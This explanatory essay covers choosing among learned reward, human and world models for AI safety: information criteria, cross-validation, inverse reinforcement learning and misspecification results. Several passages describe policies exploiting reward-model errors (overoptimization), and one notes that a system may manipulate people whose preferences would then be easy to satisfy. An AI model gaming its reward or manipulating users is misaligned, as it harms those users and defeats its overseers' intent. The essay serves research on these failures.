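# Choosing among learned models of human preferences and of the world in AI safety

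## What is being chosen, and the standard ways of choosing

Model selection is the task of choosing one model from a set of candidates, or a weighting of several, by a stated criterion. Statisticians developed most of the criteria for problems such as picking the variables in a regression. The same task comes up in AI safety because developers train and supervise many AI systems with learned models of what people want, how people's behavior reveals what they want, and what an action will do, none of which they can write down directly. Usually several models fit the available data about equally well but can still differ on cases outside it. A system that acts on a bad model can do things nobody wanted even though its test scores look fine.

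### Three kinds of learned model

A reward model is a learned function that scores an output or action by how much people would prefer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was, and one chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. A reward model fitted to many such comparisons scores answers that no one has compared.

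Developers usually first train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The system's rule for picking its outputs is called its policy. People can compare only a limited number of answers, so for most of training the reward model scores answers in place of a human overseer.

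A human model is an assumption or a learned rule about how a person's preferences produce their choices, including their mistakes. Suppose a listener skips slow songs every weekday morning. If a music app treats every skip as dislike, it will stop playing slow songs. If its human model allows for a listener who is rushing to work, the app will give less weight to the skips and more to the songs played in the evening. The human model is used to infer preferences from recorded behavior, before there is any reward to optimize. It also matters for oversight, because a system has to interpret people's corrections as well.

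A world model predicts what happens next, given a situation and an action. A delivery robot might use one to predict whether it will tip over if it drives off a curb. In reinforcement learning, "model" means a probability law for the next state, P(s′ | s, a), together with a reward function, r(s, a) (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). A world model supplies the probability law, and a reward model supplies the reward function. Developers can train a policy inside the world model or use it to compare plans, and an overseer can look at a plan's predicted consequences before approving it.

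### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The most familiar one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B),

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of the reward: adding 10 to every score changes no probability.

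The rule is itself a fairly crude model of humans. It assumes that people pick the better answer more often as the gap in quality widens, and that their errors are random. Liu and colleagues describe real feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. A single reward function cannot represent differences between annotators.

Developers then look for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. That means maximizing the log-likelihood,

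ln L = Σ ln σ(r(xᵢ, preferred answer) − r(xᵢ, rejected answer)),

with the sum running over all comparisons. Guessing 50 percent every time earns −0.693 per comparison, and confident, correct prediction earns close to zero. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and the fitting is ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features.

### How a choice can go wrong

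A constructed example has 1,000 comparisons and two candidate preference models. One model has 3 parameters: weights for length, politeness and factual accuracy. The other has 40 parameters and can also represent, for example, a preference for long answers about recipes and short answers about train times.

The 3-parameter model may underfit, meaning it is too simple to express a real pattern. It has only one weight for length, which it must apply to answers about both recipes and trains. The 40-parameter model may overfit, meaning it fits chance patterns in its data that do not recur. If answers with semicolons happened to lose in these 1,000 comparisons, it can learn to score such answers lower even though no one dislikes semicolons.

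A better fit to the training data does not show which of these has happened. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, demonstrated this with simulated time series in which each value depended on the previous three. They fitted models that used from 1 to 15 previous values. Each added value reduced the error on the data used for fitting, but the error on new data was lowest with three.

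A set of candidate models is misspecified when none of them is the true model. Ding and colleagues also simulated this case, using a process that none of their candidates could reproduce exactly, and the best model size kept growing with the amount of data. A set that contains the true model can behave like a misspecified one when data are scarce. In a simulation where each value depended on the previous ten, a smaller, false model predicted better than the true one with only 100 or 500 observations, because ten weights were too many to estimate well. Human preferences are surely too complicated for a model with 3 or 40 weights to capture exactly, so misspecification is the normal case when learning them.

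These are all errors of prediction, whereas regret is the true reward lost by acting on the chosen model instead of acting optimally. If J(π) is the expected true reward of a policy π, π* is the best policy and π̂ is the policy that the chosen model leads to, then regret = J(π*) − J(π̂). A model can be wrong about many things and still have zero regret if its errors never change which action ranks highest.

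One source of regret is overoptimization, which means optimizing a learned reward so far that the true reward stops rising or falls. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy can drift from its starting point during training and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. Developers commonly penalize this drift by maximizing the learned reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy. Researchers have measured overoptimization directly in experiments where they know the true reward.

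### Held-out data and cross-validation

The simplest guard against overfitting is to fit each candidate on a training set and test it on data held out from training. The score may be the held-out loss, which is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made), or the held-out accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher reward. These scores can rank candidates differently because a correct prediction made at 51 percent counts the same toward accuracy as one made at 99 percent but has a much higher loss.

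A single split wastes data and gives a score that depends partly on luck. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into five parts, trains the model five times, each time leaving out a different part and scoring the model on it, and averages the five scores. The extreme version leaves out one observation at a time. Both versions estimate the error on new data of the same kind. This limits their use for reward models, because a policy under training produces answers unlike those that people compared.

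### The Akaike and Bayesian criteria

Refitting a model many times used to be expensive, and statisticians looked for formulas that would correct the training score without it. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, from 1974, is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the maximized likelihood. Lower is better. AIC estimates relative error on new data. The reasoning behind the penalty is that a useless parameter still picks up some accidents in the training data and raises ln L by about half a unit on average. On new data those accidents are gone, and the same parameter costs about another half unit. The training score therefore flatters a model by roughly one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, and the formula doubles everything. With large samples and well-behaved models, leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC come to the same thing.

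Gideon Schwarz's Bayesian criterion, from 1978, is

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where n is the number of observations. It approximates a different quantity, the probability of the data under a model before anyone has fitted its parameters. Analysts use it to find the most plausible candidate, and, as *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for fitting formulas to data, points out, that use assumes that the true model is in the set.

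Now suppose that the 3-parameter model reaches a log-likelihood of −620 on the 1,000 comparisons and the 40-parameter model reaches −570.

| | 3 parameters | 40 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| −2 ln L | 1,240 | 1,140 |
| AIC penalty, 2k | 6 | 80 |
| **AIC** | 1,246 | **1,220** |
| BIC penalty, k ln n | 21 | 276 |
| **BIC** | **1,261** | 1,416 |

The 40-parameter model has the better AIC, and the 3-parameter model has the better BIC by a wide margin. The 37 extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by 50, an average of 1.35 per parameter. That is more than the 1 unit per parameter needed to improve AIC, but less than the 3.45 (half of ln 1,000) needed to improve BIC with 1,000 observations.

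The large model's extra parameters almost certainly capture something real, even though its BIC is worse. Ding and colleagues note that superfluous parameters reduce −2 ln L by a random amount that approximately follows a chi-square distribution. If the small model is a special case of the large one, 37 useless parameters should reduce it by about 37, give or take 9. The actual reduction is 100. The large model has the worse BIC because 1,000 comparisons are few for estimating 40 weights from a vague prior. If the log-likelihood kept improving by 0.05 per comparison, the BIC ranking would flip at about 3,000 comparisons.

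*To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) reports the view that AIC and BIC estimate different things, although people almost always treat them as rivals. Ding and colleagues compared the two in simulations, scoring each by its efficiency, which is the excess prediction error of the best candidate divided by that of the selected one, so that 1 is perfect. With 500 observations and a true model of order three, BIC scored 0.99 and AIC 0.78. When no candidate was true, AIC scored 0.77 and BIC 0.56. When the true model had ten weights and there were too few data, AIC scored 0.71 and BIC 0.55.

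AIC, or a criterion that behaves like it, suits a reward model whose only job is to predict choices. BIC is better suited to stating which features people care about when wrongly including one would be a serious error, as when an auditor reports that annotators reward flattery. No criterion can fully combine these strengths. Ding and colleagues cite a proof that a method sure to find the true model, given enough data, cannot also have the best worst-case rate of improvement in prediction. They also describe a compromise, the bridge criterion, which performed nearly as well as the better of AIC and BIC in all three simulations.

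### Description length, evidence and averaging

Minimum description length treats selection as compression. Imagine sending someone the 1,000 preference labels. Sent raw, they take 1,000 bits. A good model makes the labels predictable and so shortens the message, but the sender must also transmit the model. In the simplest version,

description length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model,

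and the best candidate has the shortest total. The 3-parameter model encodes the labels in 895 bits and the 40-parameter model in 822. A parameter needs only enough precision to match the data, which works out at about half of log₂ n, or 5 bits. The totals are 909 and 1,022 bits. By this count the 40-parameter model fails to compress the labels at all. The totals are just BIC in other units, and more refined codes can charge less for parameters, but the picture is useful because it gives "simple" a definite meaning: short to describe. It needs no assumption that any candidate is true.

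Bayesian evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, is the quantity that BIC approximates:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw.

Here D is the data, M the model, w its parameters and p(w | M) the prior, the weight each parameter setting has before the data arrive. The integral gives the probability of generating the data with parameters drawn at random from the prior. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with points on a straight line. A one-parameter line and a polynomial with 100 terms can both fit the points exactly. But the polynomial can also generate a huge variety of other datasets, so its probability is spread thinly across them, and the line has much higher evidence without any separate penalty for complexity.

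The penalty appears when the integral is approximated as the best-fit likelihood times an "Occam factor", which is the width of the parameter range still plausible after seeing the data divided by the width of the prior. Each parameter's plausible range shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with k parameters the factor shrinks like n^(−k/2). Multiplying its logarithm by −2 gives the k ln n term in BIC.

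Evidence also equals the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each data point given the ones before it. A model with a very broad prior predicts the first points badly, and those early predictions keep its evidence low even though it learns quickly and then predicts well. Lotfi and colleagues argue that evidence is the right tool for comparing fixed hypotheses but a poor one for predicting which trained model will do best on new data. They found cases among neural networks where evidence and performance on new data were negatively correlated. As a partial remedy, they leave the early predictions out of the product.

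An analyst can also average the candidates' predictions instead of picking one model. Bayesian model averaging weights each candidate's prediction by its probability given the data, which is proportional to its evidence times its prior probability. A similar scheme gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−AIC/2), so two models with AIC scores of 100 and 102 would get about 73 and 27 percent of the weight. Averaging helps when the scores are this close, because discarding the second model would ignore real uncertainty. It helps little with the two preference models. The 3-parameter model gets about one part in 440,000 of the weight under AIC but nearly all of it when BIC stands in for the evidence, so the analyst still has to decide which of the two criteria's questions to ask.

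### Why parameter counts fail for large networks

In the small example, k is a fair measure of flexibility, but modern reward models are different. Developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. Liu and colleagues list an internal representation of 4,096 numbers for the language model LLaMA 7B. If developers train only a weighted sum of those numbers, k is 4,096, but if they train the whole network, it is about 7 billion.

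Suppose a network with 7 billion parameters is fitted to 100,000 comparisons. Perfect prediction would lower −2 ln L by about 139,000 relative to coin-flipping, but the AIC penalty is 14 billion and the BIC penalty is about 80 billion. Both formulas would therefore rank coin-flipping above any network of this size, however well it predicted people's choices.

Parameter counting is clearly "a poor proxy for model complexity", as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) puts it. The paper points out that even polynomials of arbitrarily high degree need not overfit if the fitting procedure favors simple ones. Many researchers explain the success of large networks by a similar built-in bias toward simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that these explanations assume simpler solutions are better, which is the claim that needs support.

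The formulas also break for a mathematical reason. They assume "regular" models, in which every setting of the parameters gives a different probability distribution and the data constrain the parameters in every direction. Neural networks are not regular, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the network's behavior. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, calls such models singular. For them, AIC no longer matches the average error on new data, and BIC no longer matches the evidence, even with unlimited data.

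Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) replaces the parameter count with a measured quantity. In the standard Bayesian case,

WAIC = −(1/n) Σ ln p̄(Xᵢ) + V/n.

The first term is the training loss, where p̄(Xᵢ) is the probability of observation i averaged over all parameter settings that remain plausible after the data. In the second term, V is the variance of ln p(Xᵢ | w) across those settings, summed over the observations. Parameters that can change without affecting any prediction add nothing to V. In a regular model that contains the truth, V is close to k, and WAIC agrees with AIC apart from a change of scale. Watanabe proved that WAIC closely matches the average error on new data, for both singular and regular models, and that in large samples it is equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation. The proof requires a condition that can fail when a model is both singular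 and misspecified. WAIC also requires a sample of plausible parameter settings, which is very hard to get for a network with billions of weights.

That mostly leaves held-out testing. It requires only a way to score predictions, not a parameter count, a prior or a theory of how the network works internally. For a large reward model, developers typically split the data once and report accuracy, because retraining five or ten times takes a lot of compute and "right on 74 percent of pairs" is easy to understand.

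How the data are split affects how reliably a held-out test picks the better model. Ding and colleagues compared two regressions, one of which included an irrelevant variable. With 20 training and 80 validation observations, the test picked the better regression 98.3 percent of the time. When they added equal numbers of observations to both sets until there were 500 in all, the figure fell to 92.5 percent. The extra training data had made the two regressions nearly equal, and the validation set had not grown enough to distinguish them as reliably. This hardly matters if the goal is only good predictions, since either regression would do, but for finding out which model is right, they recommend holding back a third or even half of the data.

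### Selecting for one quantity of interest

All of these criteria grade a model on its overall fit. Gerda Claeskens and Nils Lid Hjort introduced the focused information criterion in 2003 for cases in which the analyst cares about one number. The analyst names the quantity, estimates it under every candidate, and picks the candidate with the smallest estimated mean squared error:

estimated error = (estimated bias)² + estimated variance.

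Simple models tend to have more bias and complex ones more variance, and the balance can differ from one quantity to the next.

Suppose an overseer wants to know how often people would want an assistant to ask before deleting files. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the 3-parameter model has a bias of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, for a mean squared error of 0.0104. The 40-parameter model has a bias of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.07, for a lower error of 0.0053. The small model could still be more accurate on how much people value politeness in general. If its bias on that question were only 0.01 and its standard deviation still 0.02, its error would be 0.0005, compared with 0.0025 for a large model with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.05.

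This seems well suited to safety work, where a few rare situations matter far more than the thousands of ordinary comparisons that dominate an average score. But the bias term is hard to estimate, because it measures distance from the unknown truth, and rare situations have the least data.

### The winner's score is too high

Chance affects every criterion computed from data, so choosing the model with the best score partly selects for luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 reward models on 500 held-out pairs each, and every model would agree with people on exactly 70 percent of new pairs. The standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best score will average around 74 percent with 20 models and about 75 percent with 100.

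In practice, candidates tested on the same pairs tend to make similar errors, which reduces the inflation. A larger test set also reduces it. With 5,000 pairs, the best of 20 would score about 71 percent. Researchers have also measured this inflation in a choice among world models. The standard remedy is to test the winner once on a third set of data that played no part in the choice. Ding and colleagues note more generally that model selection is exploratory and that confirmation takes a follow-up study. They add that a "lucky winner" among close competitors may still predict about as well as any of them, so the choice can be fine even if the winner's score is wrong.

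The same arithmetic applies once the reward model is in place and a policy searches many possible answers for the one with the highest reward. The scores are noisy, so a longer search gives the policy more chances to find answers that score highly because the reward model is mistaken.

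## Theory: why data and simplicity do not settle what people want

The standard criteria trade off how well a model's predictions fit the data against how simple its form is. But we can directly observe only people's choices, not their preferences, and a choice depends on both what someone wants and how well they pursue it. Two models can therefore make the same prediction for every choice but imply different preferences.

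### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of someone's situations and actions to infer the reward they were pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. The analyst assumes a human model, which gives the probability of each action under any candidate reward, and typically fits the reward by maximizing the log-likelihood of the recorded actions, as developers do when they fit a reward to comparisons of answers.

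Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common human models:

- **Optimal:** the person always takes an action with the highest long-run value.
- **Boltzmann-rational:** the person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. A large β means few mistakes, and β = 0 means random choice. For a single choice between two answers, with β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.
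- **Maximum causal entropy:** the person maximizes reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping their actions random.

The first model assumes people make no mistakes, and the other two treat mistakes as noise around good behavior. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting off work they care about, and these do not average out with more data.

### Many explanations for the same behavior

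An obvious response is to infer the mistakes along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether this can work. They call the human model a planner, p. It contains all of the person's skills and biases, and it maps a reward function R to a policy π, so π = p(R). They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so more observation cannot help.

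Even then, every reward function remains possible. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always returns π.

Suppose Ana eats fruit in the afternoon and cake late at night. She actually prefers fruit both times, valuing it at 1 and cake at 0, but she gives in to cake when she is tired. A kitchen helper infers her preferences and then decides which food to serve her.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | Helper serves (afternoon, night) | Regret |
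|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | fruit 1, cake 0 | picks the better food in the afternoon, cake at night | fruit, fruit | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | fruit in the afternoon and cake at night, whatever the reward | anything | 0 to 2 |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever Ana does, otherwise 0 | picks the highest reward | fruit, cake | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever Ana does, otherwise 0 | picks the lowest reward | cake, fruit | 1 |
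| Reversed | fruit −1, cake 0 | picks the worse food in the afternoon, cake at night | cake, cake | 2 |

All five pairs predict the same behavior, so no held-out test can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, meaning that they reproduce the behavior without explaining it. Even if Ana says in the morning that she regrets the cake, the pairs still can't be distinguished, because saying so is one more action in her policy, and the indifferent planner can return that too.

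The helper also cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards, which shows that if every reward function is possible, then whatever a system does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

### Why a simplicity prior does not pick the true pair

Results of this kind usually go away once simple explanations get more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. This is an idealized version of minimum description length. Their argument has three steps:

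1. Take the shortest program for any pair (p, R) that fits the behavior. A short extra instruction, "apply p to R", turns it into a program for the policy π. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the reward is 1 if an action matches π and 0 otherwise, and the planner is a short loop that finds the highest reward.
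3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant, c, longer than the simplest pair of any kind. The true pair cannot be simpler by more than c.

The reversed pair is even easier to construct, since it takes only a minus sign on the reward and another inside the planner. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what Ana wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a simplicity prior would favor the wrong answer. The true pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information beyond the behavior itself. The conjecture seems plausible, but the case against simplicity only requires that the degenerate pairs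 be about as simple as the true one.

The weak point is the phrase "about as simple". Program length depends on the programming language, and a prior that halves a candidate's weight for every extra bit gives a candidate that is 10 bits longer about 1/1,000 of the weight. Someone could even design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, though doing so on purpose would require already knowing the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which is an informal judgment.

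They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others creates new ones.

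### What normative assumptions would add

Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are claims about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior, and no record of behavior can establish them. One example is "People choose food better when they are rested," which supports the reading that Ana wants fruit and rules out the reversed pair.

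Such assumptions might come from the process that produced the behavior. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. She wants the money if she calls because she judges from the cards that her chances are good, and she wants Bob to win if she calls because she takes his confidence as a sign that he will. Since the action is the same in both cases, an observer has to look at the algorithm behind it to tell them apart. The observer must also know what the parts of the algorithm stand for, which is much harder with a brain than with a labeled program.

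People also disagree about normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Others they cite found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who builds one view of rationality into a system is making a choice that some of its users would reject.

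The choice also affects what a system may do to people. Suppose an advertiser manipulates someone into buying a product. One pair that fits the purchase treats it as evidence of a real preference, and another treats it as a sign that the advertiser has overridden the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a system that assigns the first reading a low probability may manipulate people if the resulting preferences would be easy enough to satisfy.

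### Good predictions with the wrong values

Degenerate pairs are extreme cases that an analyst would normally leave out. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe a more ordinary failure, in which a misspecified human model looks sensible and predicts well but gets the values wrong.

Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 percent of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but if a small flaw makes it wrong on two days, it scores only 98 percent. A developer who chose the more accurate model would then build a system that gives this person more boring work.

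The wrong model can also have the higher log-likelihood. Suppose the first model gives "boring task" a probability of 0.99 every day, while the second predicts every day correctly but only with probability 0.9, because its estimate of how much the person minds the work is uncertain. Their log-likelihoods over the 100 days are −5.6 and −10.5. With equal numbers of parameters, the first model, which has the wrong values, would score better on both AIC and BIC.

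Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behavior may be detailed enough to distinguish between goals. Someone who studies for an exam will study differently from someone who likes reading, and a model with the right goal could pick up the difference. They accept that this is reasonable but reply that a model with a more accurate mechanism does not always predict better in practice. In language modeling, models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees, even though linguistic theory favors trees.

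They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that allowed only for noisy optimal choice assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finished it, that probability returned to about where it had started, because the model now attributed all her behavior to noise. A second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Hyperbolic discounting helped a lot here, but someone had to think of that bias and add it to the candidate set.

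### How much error the standard human models tolerate

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong one can be before it gives a bad reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) analyze this question assuming unlimited data. Let g be how the person actually turns a reward into behavior, and f the human model the analyst assumes. If R* is the true reward, the analyst observes the policy g(R*) and infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) matches it. Skalse and Abate ask whether R̂ has the same best policies as R*, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

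| Assumed human model | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none (the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann-rational | any behavior in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | some, with no simple description | only a wrong α |

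Suppose a commuter takes route A 50 percent of the time, route B 30 percent and route C 20 percent. She prefers C to B but often forgets that C exists. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model correctly infers that A is best but ranks B above C. If A closes, a navigation app that uses the inferred reward will recommend B, although she would prefer C. Ana's late-night cake is a worse departure from the model because the choice she is most likely to make is not her best one, so the analyst gets even the best action wrong.

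None of the three models is robust to a wrong assumption about the environment's dynamics or about the discount factor, which is the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Suppose someone's discount factor is 0.9 per day and the analyst assumes 0.99. The person chooses a reward of 10 now over one of 15 in five days, because 15 × 0.9⁵ is only 8.9. If the analyst knows only the first reward's value, they will infer that the second is worth at most 10.5. A system using that estimate would give up the reward of 15 for something worth 12. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

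These results require the best policies, or the full ranking of policies, to match exactly. Skalse and Abate point out that a slightly wrong discount factor will presumably give a similar reward, and that some counterexamples disappear if only certain kinds of reward are possible. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they therefore measured the size of the error. They remove any difference between two reward functions that never affects the ranking of policies, rescale both to the same length, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 when the two functions rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order.

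A human model is continuous if small changes in the reward produce small changes in behavior, as in the Boltzmann model. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any continuous human model and a broad enough set of possible rewards, an arbitrarily small departure in behavior can produce an error arbitrarily close to 1.

Suppose a person choosing between two options values A above B by 0.01, and β is 1. The Boltzmann model predicts that they will choose A 50.25 percent of the time. But the person has a slight habit of picking B, so they choose A only 49.75 percent of the time. An analyst using the Boltzmann model would infer that B is better by 0.01, so an error of half a percentage point in the predicted choice rate reverses the inferred ranking.

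If the person is almost indifferent, this mistake loses only 0.01 in value per choice, and the distance greatly overstates how bad it is. But the same percentages arise if A is better by 10 and β is 0.001. This could describe people who compare long technical documents in a few minutes, when much depends on the answer but their choices are close to random. The same half-point error then loses 10 per choice. The analyst cannot tell from the choices alone which case it is.

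### When a better human model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure the human model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones.

Hong and colleagues first prove that if actions are continuous, then for any dataset and any assumed model there is a possible human whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. The proof raises the probability of actions in tiny windows around those in the dataset. They consider such a human unlikely in practice, which seems right, because real biases do not depend on which actions an analyst has recorded.

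Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely again. Under this assumption, and if the data determine a unique θ,

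average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where θ̂ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one and D is the average divergence over the situations the person visits. If c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.2. Making the human model four times more accurate, in terms of D, halves that limit.

The assumption can fail in very simple settings, such as Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They also bound D for two biases, but these bounds can be very loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on D is about 167. For comparison, the divergence of a coin that always lands heads from a fair coin is 0.69.

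Their experiments gave better results than these bounds suggest. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to the future, while the analyst assumed noisily optimal behavior. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the analyst inferred the landing pad's position from the actions of players who had wrong beliefs about the physics or too little practice.

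Hong and colleagues also collected games from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human behavior. The analyst's human model mixed this policy with a near-optimal player. The error in the inferred landing position fell as the imitation policy's share of the mixture rose.

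This evidence is encouraging but limited. The unknown reward was a single number, and the human model improved by moving directly toward the policy that the experiment used as the truth. Developers do not have that policy and instead choose among rival human models. A model that predicts better may be further from the truth about values, as in the example of the 99 boring days.

### How far the optimistic result answers the pessimistic ones

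The theorems do not contradict each other, because they measure error differently. In the choice between A and B, A's true lead is 0.01 and its inferred lead is −0.01, so the squared error is 0.0004. This is about the maximum that Hong and colleagues' bound allows when D is 0.00005 and c is about 0.25. The error is tiny by their measure but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's. If the true lead is 10 and β is 0.001, c falls to about 0.00000025, and the bound still holds but allows a squared error of 400, which is too large for it to offer any protection.

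Skalse and Abate make the related objection that two rewards can be close in parameter distance and still rank policies in opposite ways. They also object that the data rarely determine a unique reward, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity holds in practice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this and add that no bound on performance is possible without knowing where the reward will be used, because some environments greatly amplify small errors.

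So the optimistic result is a good reason to work on human models when choices are informative, the stakes are clear and the likely biases are mild. It does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because D compares the person's behavior with the assumed model's behavior at the true reward, which the analyst does not know. The analyst can only check the fit at the inferred reward, and that fit can be perfect even when D is large. The fit is perfect for both Ana's greedy pair and the person with a slight habit of picking B.

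Analysts can measure D directly only for people whose goals they know some other way, for example because an experimenter told the players where to land. For everyone else, they need a normative assumption, even if they learn people's biases from data.

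## Theory: why accurate prediction does not guarantee good decisions

Even a developer who knows what people want has to find a model that leads to good actions, and the usual tests do not measure whether a model does this. Held-out accuracy and log-likelihood average a model's errors over existing data, whereas optimizing against the model pushes a policy toward the highest scores, including those that are high by mistake.

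### One wrong score in a thousand

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 responses to a prompt and ranks them all correctly, except that it gives the worst response the top score. Of the 499,500 pairs of responses, the model misranks only the 999 that include the worst one. Its pairwise accuracy is 99.8 percent, but a system that picks the highest-scoring response will pick the worst one.

A second reward model ranks the best 100 and the worst 100 responses correctly but orders the 800 in between at random. It gets about 159,800 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 68 percent. But its top-ranked response is still the best one, so its regret is zero.

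The harm from using the first model depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 (the worst response) to 1 (the best), and the system draws some responses at random and returns the one with the highest score.

| Responses drawn | 1 | 10 | 31 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0 |

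A small sample rarely includes the worst response, so the reward model is useful at first. Beyond about 31 responses, the growing chance of including the worst one outweighs the benefit of having more to choose from. A single wrong score causes this overoptimization, and the average score from the reward model keeps rising throughout.

In a test on 5,000 random pairs, this model would make about 10 mistakes, all involving the same response. Reading the mistakes would reveal the problem, but someone who only counted them would choose this model over the one with 68 percent accuracy. Weighting mistakes by the harm they cause could reverse that choice.

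### When low error does limit regret

If a reward model is within e of the true reward on every response, picking the response it scores highest loses at most 2e in true reward compared with picking the best one. In the worst case, the model scores the chosen response e too high and the best response e too low.

Held-out tests measure average error instead. A low enough average error also guarantees low regret, because regret cannot exceed the average absolute error divided by the probability of the rarest response in the test data. With 1,000 equally likely responses and rewards between 0 and 1, an average error of 0.0001 limits regret to 0.1. An average error of 0.001 allows a regret of 1, as in the example above. This guarantee is almost useless for language models, because they can produce so many responses that most have a tiny probability.

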